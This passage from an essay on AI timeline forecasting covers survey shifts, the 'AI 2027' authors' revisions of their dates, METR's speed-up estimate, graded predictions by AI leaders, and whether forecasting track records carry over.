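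That spring survey, Wave 8, repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Averages rose among experts and superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one point on the ten-point scale. Another 15% rose by more than one point, and 11% fell by more than one point. The clearest change was in which level people thought most likely, with the share of experts choosing "technology of the century" growing from 38% to 53%.

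In Wave 8, the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The next two waves covered AI's risks and benefits and had no new forecast of that date. Many of their forecasts depend on how fast AI advances, so only those for the pace that occurs can be scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

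### How the "AI 2027" authors moved their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", have left an unusually good record of how their views changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, the dates by which each thought AGI was as likely as not to exist.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
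|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's early forecasts show the risk of correcting for other people's motives. In 2021 he was applying a rule of thumb that people drawn to AI are biased towards short timelines. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the true scores on those two tests were also in the far tail of what an earlier group of forecasters had thought possible. Lifland's rule of thumb may have been right about people drawn to AI, but he couldn't use it to predict how fast the scores would rise.

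Both men moved their dates later during 2025, and several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a new *median*. These can be years apart even in the same forecast. Someone who gives 20% to 2027 and 10% to each of the next eight years has a mode of 2027 and a median at the end of 2030.

They lengthened their timelines before 2027 arrived, which doesn't fit the charge that they were rescuing a failed prophecy. Other forecasters lengthened theirs at the same time for ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cites the fact that the year hadn't brought the unusually fast progress its author had thought quite possible.

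Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. The February estimate depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought this method was worse. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's boost to research and programming had reached only 17% of the prediction. A co-author of the scenario replied that company revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

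In April 2026 both brought their forecasts for automated programming forward again, by about a year and a half. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes these changes from the outside. FutureSearch's forecasters had worked on the original timelines and had always expected slower progress. They saw the authors' forecasts move towards FutureSearch's date of 2032 during 2025, then move earlier again in 2026. FutureSearch also moved its own date earlier, but only to 2031.

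The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues said they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

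Their main evidence was METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update from 凤凰网, shows how much rests on one estimate. METR combined many tests into a single index of Anthropic's models, which had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

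Lifland and colleagues translate METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI itself. METR credited AI with 80% of the 0.9 increase over a baseline rate of 1, which gives about that figure. If the true rate were 1.1, the bottom of the wider range, the same calculation would give 1.08, and most of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

If METR is right, the authors' earlier forecasts were too slow. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. On this measure, progress had gone from well behind "AI 2027" to five months ahead of it. So the people with perhaps the strongest public stake in fast progress had underestimated it, which counts against the theory that their stake determines their forecasts. It doesn't prove that the new forecast is unbiased. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, grief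 and anger about it, and a frightened person can give one striking report too much weight, as forecasters did with o3.

The new forecast will get a score soon, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters could say that companies or governments slowed development. They should decide now what would count as a substantial slowdown.

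### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known people have expected far too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions, five of which had settled by September 2026. It marks four of those five as misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

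The ledger lists the predictions that got the most attention, and people get attention by being extreme, so its one success in five doesn't estimate how often AI leaders are right. We also can't calculate a proper signed error from it, because the public versions of the predictions came without probabilities. The error would be 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 if the speakers were certain, but only 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 if each privately meant 30%.

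Even so, these misses are the clearest cases of people overrating AI's pace. Three of the four speakers had companies to promote, but Hinton didn't, and he also expected progress much too soon. The misses also differ in kind, because a prediction about radiologists depends on hospitals, regulators and patients as well as on the technology. A forecaster can be right about how well a machine will read X-rays and still be wrong about whether radiologists will have jobs.

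Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be scored the same way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one that included what to expect along the way would have been better. Its author thought the prediction was unlikely to come true, and tried to define it clearly enough for events to prove it right or wrong. Whether readers expect the prediction to succeed or fail, it would help them to read that definition before the date arrives.

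### Whether a good record carries over

Accuracy on near-term questions in the 2022 tournament gave little guidance on what to believe about the long term, because the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored −0.014 on average on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later scored +0.059. Higher scores are better, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is trivial (p = 0.39).

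One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, had very different timelines largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Resolving more benchmark questions will not settle that disagreement. Questions about revenue, jobs or completed research would help more, and the tournament's next batch, due in 2030, includes several. Another question in that batch is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

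A forecaster's record on one subject may not carry over to another, either. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed its date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checked the scenario's claims by type and found that Kokotajlo was mostly right about the technology, including chatbots, agents and the size of training runs. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. "AI 2027" shows a similar pattern so far, since China hasn't merged its AI companies' efforts as the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to trust his date for a superhuman researcher, but it gives much less reason to trust his predictions about how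 governments will respond.

A person's own past errors are still the best guide to their next forecast on the same kind of question, if they use them cautiously. The forecaster who said 30% ten times and saw six events happen would have to multiply the odds by 3.5 to turn each future 30% into 60%. Ten related questions don't justify so large a correction. The forecaster could instead go about halfway and multiply the odds by 1.9, which turns 30% into about 45% and 90% into about 94%. They should write both the original and the corrected number beside each new question, and after another twenty results, use whichever column has the lower Brier score.
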